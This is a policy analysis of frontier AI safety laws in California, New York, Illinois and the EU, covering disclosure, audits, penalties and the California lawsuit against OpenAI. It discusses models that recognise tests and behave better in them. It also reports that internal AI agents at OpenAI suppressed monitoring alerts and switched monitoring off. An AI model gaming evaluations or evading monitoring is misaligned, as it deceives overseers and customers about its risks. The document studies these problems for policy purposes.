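New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a renegotiated version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of SB 53, including its definitions and its reliance on the firm's own framework. Two of its differences from SB 53 matter for incentives. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours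 instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

That office can write further reporting and publication rules without new legislation. For instance, it could require developers who report finding no dangerous behaviour to state how many times they tried to provoke it. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53.

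Illinois went further by adding an audit. Its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). From January 2028, the Act requires firms to publish a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the firm complied with the law's disclosure rules and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The firm must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

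The Illinois audit would catch a developer that promised a test and skipped it, but a developer that promised little could receive a clean report. Illinois also requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes it easier to compare firms' results, though the comparison will mean little if each firm has run different tests.

### The European Union: compulsory tests, mostly private results

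The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four laws that directly orders developers to test their models. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents.

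A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks before release and have independent outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined but must still comply with the Act.

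Customers see little of this. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but their test results go into technical documents that the AI Office can request. Under the code, developers also publish summaries of the framework and the risk reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Compulsory testing works in the economic models because the results reach the market, whereas in Europe it has to work mainly through officials, who since August 2026 have been able to demand documents, evaluate a model themselves, fine the developer and have a model withdrawn.

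| Law | Must the firm test? | What the public gets | What only officials get | Who checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Only as its own framework promises | The framework, and summaries of results for each new model | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
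| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only as its own framework promises | The framework, and summaries of results for each new model | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | An office that receives the reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Only as its own framework promises | The framework, summaries of results, a redacted audit report | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | A private auditor every year; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
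| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Yes, for models with systemic risk | A summary of training data, and some safety summaries under the code | Test results, full risk reports, incident reports | The AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois penalties come from the version of the bill that Illinois General Assembly members passed on its way to becoming law.

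### Why an honest result can mislead

A firm can obey a disclosure rule, publish only true statements and still leave customers with the wrong impression, because it designs and runs most of the tests itself. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every thousand attempts to extract it. A team that makes 5,000 attempts has a 99 per cent chance of seeing the fault, while a team that makes 100 has about a 10 per cent chance and so can truthfully report, nine times out of ten, that it found no dangerous behaviour. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment and its result, but does not require the summary to include the number of attempts.

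This lets a developer escape in much the same way as the firms in Golding's model, which hid bad results by claiming to have none. It may be easier for the developer, since a brief search produces a real document with a reassuring conclusion.

Models that recognise tests create a separate problem, which even a thorough developer may be unable to solve. Suppose a careless developer's model gives harmful help in response to 10 per cent of risky requests in real use, but recognises four in five tests and gives no harmful help in those. It will fail 2 per cent of its tests. A careful developer's model that gives harmful help 3 per cent of the time, and never recognises a test, will fail 3 per cent. Customers comparing the published results would choose the more dangerous model.

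In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort a thousand prompts and transcripts by whether they came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.92 and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well over a year old, scored 0.83. Models' ability to recognise a test when asked removes the main reason to assume that they behave the same way in tests as in real use, though it does not prove that they behave differently.

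Tests can still provide useful evidence, especially when a model fails them. A failure under any conditions shows that the model can do something dangerous, while a pass may show only that nobody found the right prompt or that the model noticed the test. Disclosure rules are therefore most informative when they reveal failures. Summaries written by the firm itself do this poorly, and redactions for trade secrets or public safety make them less informative still. However, SB 53 requires the firm to explain what kind of information it has removed and to keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

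### What firms published before the laws took hold

Most available studies of what developers publish predate the laws, so they provide a baseline for judging the laws' effects. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52 per cent. The American laws now enforce frameworks of this kind, so most companies' enforceable promises started out weak.

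The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building, testing and selling their models. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

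The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 may partly reflect established firms becoming more secretive once they had won customers' trust, since Meta's and Mistral's scores fell by roughly half or more. But the averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers also made the questions harder and changed the set of companies. The index also covers matters that have little to do with safety, such as training data and energy use. OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' study of promises to the White House but seventh of thirteen in this index, so a company's rank depends heavily on what researchers choose to count.

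The better test of SB 53 will be to repeat both studies on documents from 2026. If scores rose most at firms above the $500 million threshold, the law would be the most likely explanation, since newcomers face almost none of its duties. If scores rose equally everywhere, pressure from customers or the events of that summer would be an equally plausible explanation. Researchers would also need to check whether the longer documents committed firms to more or only described more, because the law rewards a firm for writing at length about a process that commits it to very little.

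### Outside auditors

Customers would have more reason to believe a result if someone other than the developer had checked it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January, six months before Illinois passed its law, proposes such checks in detail. It argues that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Published reports rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld an unfavourable finding. An auditor could see the confidential details and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with a company's books.

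They want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. An auditor would interview staff, read records of how decisions were made, and see how the company divides its computing power. The public record lacks this evidence on whether developers have cut safety effort. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

The proposal grades audits by how much the auditors must trust the company. At the first of four "AI Assurance Levels", which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and assess risks across the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by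 the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a law could not today require an audit that would reliably catch a developer determined to cheat.

Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. The Illinois General Assembly barred developers from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and nothing in the audit provisions prevents it from hiring a more lenient one the following year. Hygiene inspectors in San Diego graded generously even though restaurants did not choose them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a non-profit body to supervise auditors under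 government-approved standards. They also call for urgent work on how to pay auditors in a way that makes them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and two, including Trout, work for a company that insures AI products. They may gain from a rule that creates demand for these services, so their estimate of what audits can achieve deserves closer scrutiny. They do admit that half of their own scale is out of reach, which counts in their favour.

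Audits could also help when a firm's reputation has become too secure. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings should expire automatically when the system changes enough to undermine them, with new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Customers then could not judge a new model by an old certificate. In the earlier calculation, customers' reliance on a long run of passes made firms careless. Illinois's yearly audit falls short of this proposal because a developer may release several models between audits.

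Even a good audit affects a developer's revenue only if customers act on it. In the earlier example, where 5 per cent of customers left after a failure, the quality premium had to be 100 on a product that costs 100. If an auditor had an 80 per cent chance of finding the same cut to safety and naming the firm, the premium would fall to 50, which is still far too high for most markets. If half of the customers left after a bad audit, it would fall to 5.

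Two of Brundage and colleagues' recommendations would push in that direction. They suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and that national authorities clarify which AI risks insurers cover. A hospital that could not buy or insure an unaudited model would leave its developer even if the hospital's managers never read audits.

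### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising to hire outside auditors although no American law yet required it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as Forbes reported in *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court, though President Trump called it morally binding.

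The accord resembles the voluntary commitments of 2023, which companies kept unevenly, but it has the advantage that an auditor's appointment is easy to verify. However, a company could choose a narrow audit and keep the report to itself. The accord creates no clear duty to test for particular dangers, and a company faces consequences for a bad audit only if customers, investors or the government choose to impose them.

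However, public promises can later gain legal force. A company that announced an outside audit and never arranged one could face a claim that it deceived its customers, and California has already brought a claim of that kind against OpenAI.

### What a bad result costs

The three American laws penalise missing documents, late reports, false statements and broken promises, but not bad test results. A firm could publish a summary stating that its model had failed a test and still release the model, provided that its own framework allowed that. The penalties are also small for firms of this size. OpenAI, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, takes in $1 million in under eleven minutes.

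Suppose that skipping four weeks of tests saves a developer $20 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the attorney general were certain to find out, unless a court counted at least twenty separate violations. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at €1.2 billion for a developer with €40 billion in annual turnover. That would deter the developer from skipping tests to save €20 million if the chance of paying it were above about 1.7 per cent. The AI Office may never impose the maximum, though, and its powers are only months old.

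SB 53 drew its first public complaint within weeks of taking effect, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework in its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. This amounted to a claim that OpenAI had broken the law, because SB 53 makes such a breach a violation. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it was confident it had complied. No penalty over the release appears to have followed. The case shows that a loosely worded framework protects the firm that wrote it. Developers that expect such disputes have a reason to keep their next frameworks vague, and prosecutors have little reason to spend a year arguing about one sentence for a $1 million penalty.

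Securities law can impose larger costs. A company selling shares to the American public must describe the material risks of buying them, and investors can sue over an important misstatement or omission. Even a small fall in Anthropic's share price erases tens of billions of dollars in market value, and its shareholders could try to recover part of the loss. This gives managers a strong reason to disclose known dangers, but the duty concerns risks to investors. It requires no safety tests, and a general warning usually satisfies it.

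Accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development spending but not a separate figure for safety research, so Anthropic could devote 93 pages of its prospectus to risks without stating what it spends on safety. A regulator that wanted that figure would have to define safety work and stop companies from relabelling ordinary product work to fit the definition. With a definition in place, the figure would be more credible than most safety claims, because accountants would check it and managers would be liable for misstating it.

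The most serious legal threat to an AI developer so far comes from laws that were not written for AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Polinsky and Shavell had this power in mind when they assumed that a regulator could find out what a firm knows. Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the break-in one of 80 known incidents.

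The suit concerns both OpenAI's conduct and its public statements. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, and wants the court to order changes and make the company surrender profits from its risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims yet. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

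If California wins, a careless test could cost a developer far more than SB 53's maximum penalty, even though no customer was hurt. Developers would then have a reason to test carefully that reputation mostly doesn't give them, because the loss would not depend on whether customers cared about Hugging Face. A published framework would also be more than a formality, since a company's own safety promises could become evidence against it.

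The same suit may make developers more reluctant to publish bad news. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. In October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A rival that found the same faults but didn't disclose them would have given a prosecutor less evidence to cite. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so withholding findings is legally risky too, but a company's lawyers may well consider that risk smaller.

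A rule could reduce that penalty for candour by requiring every developer to report such faults publicly and under its own name. A company that published bad news would then reveal no more than its competitors had to. Under SB 53, developers report incidents to officials and the public sees anonymous totals, so for now a developer that tells the public about its own failures does so largely by choice.
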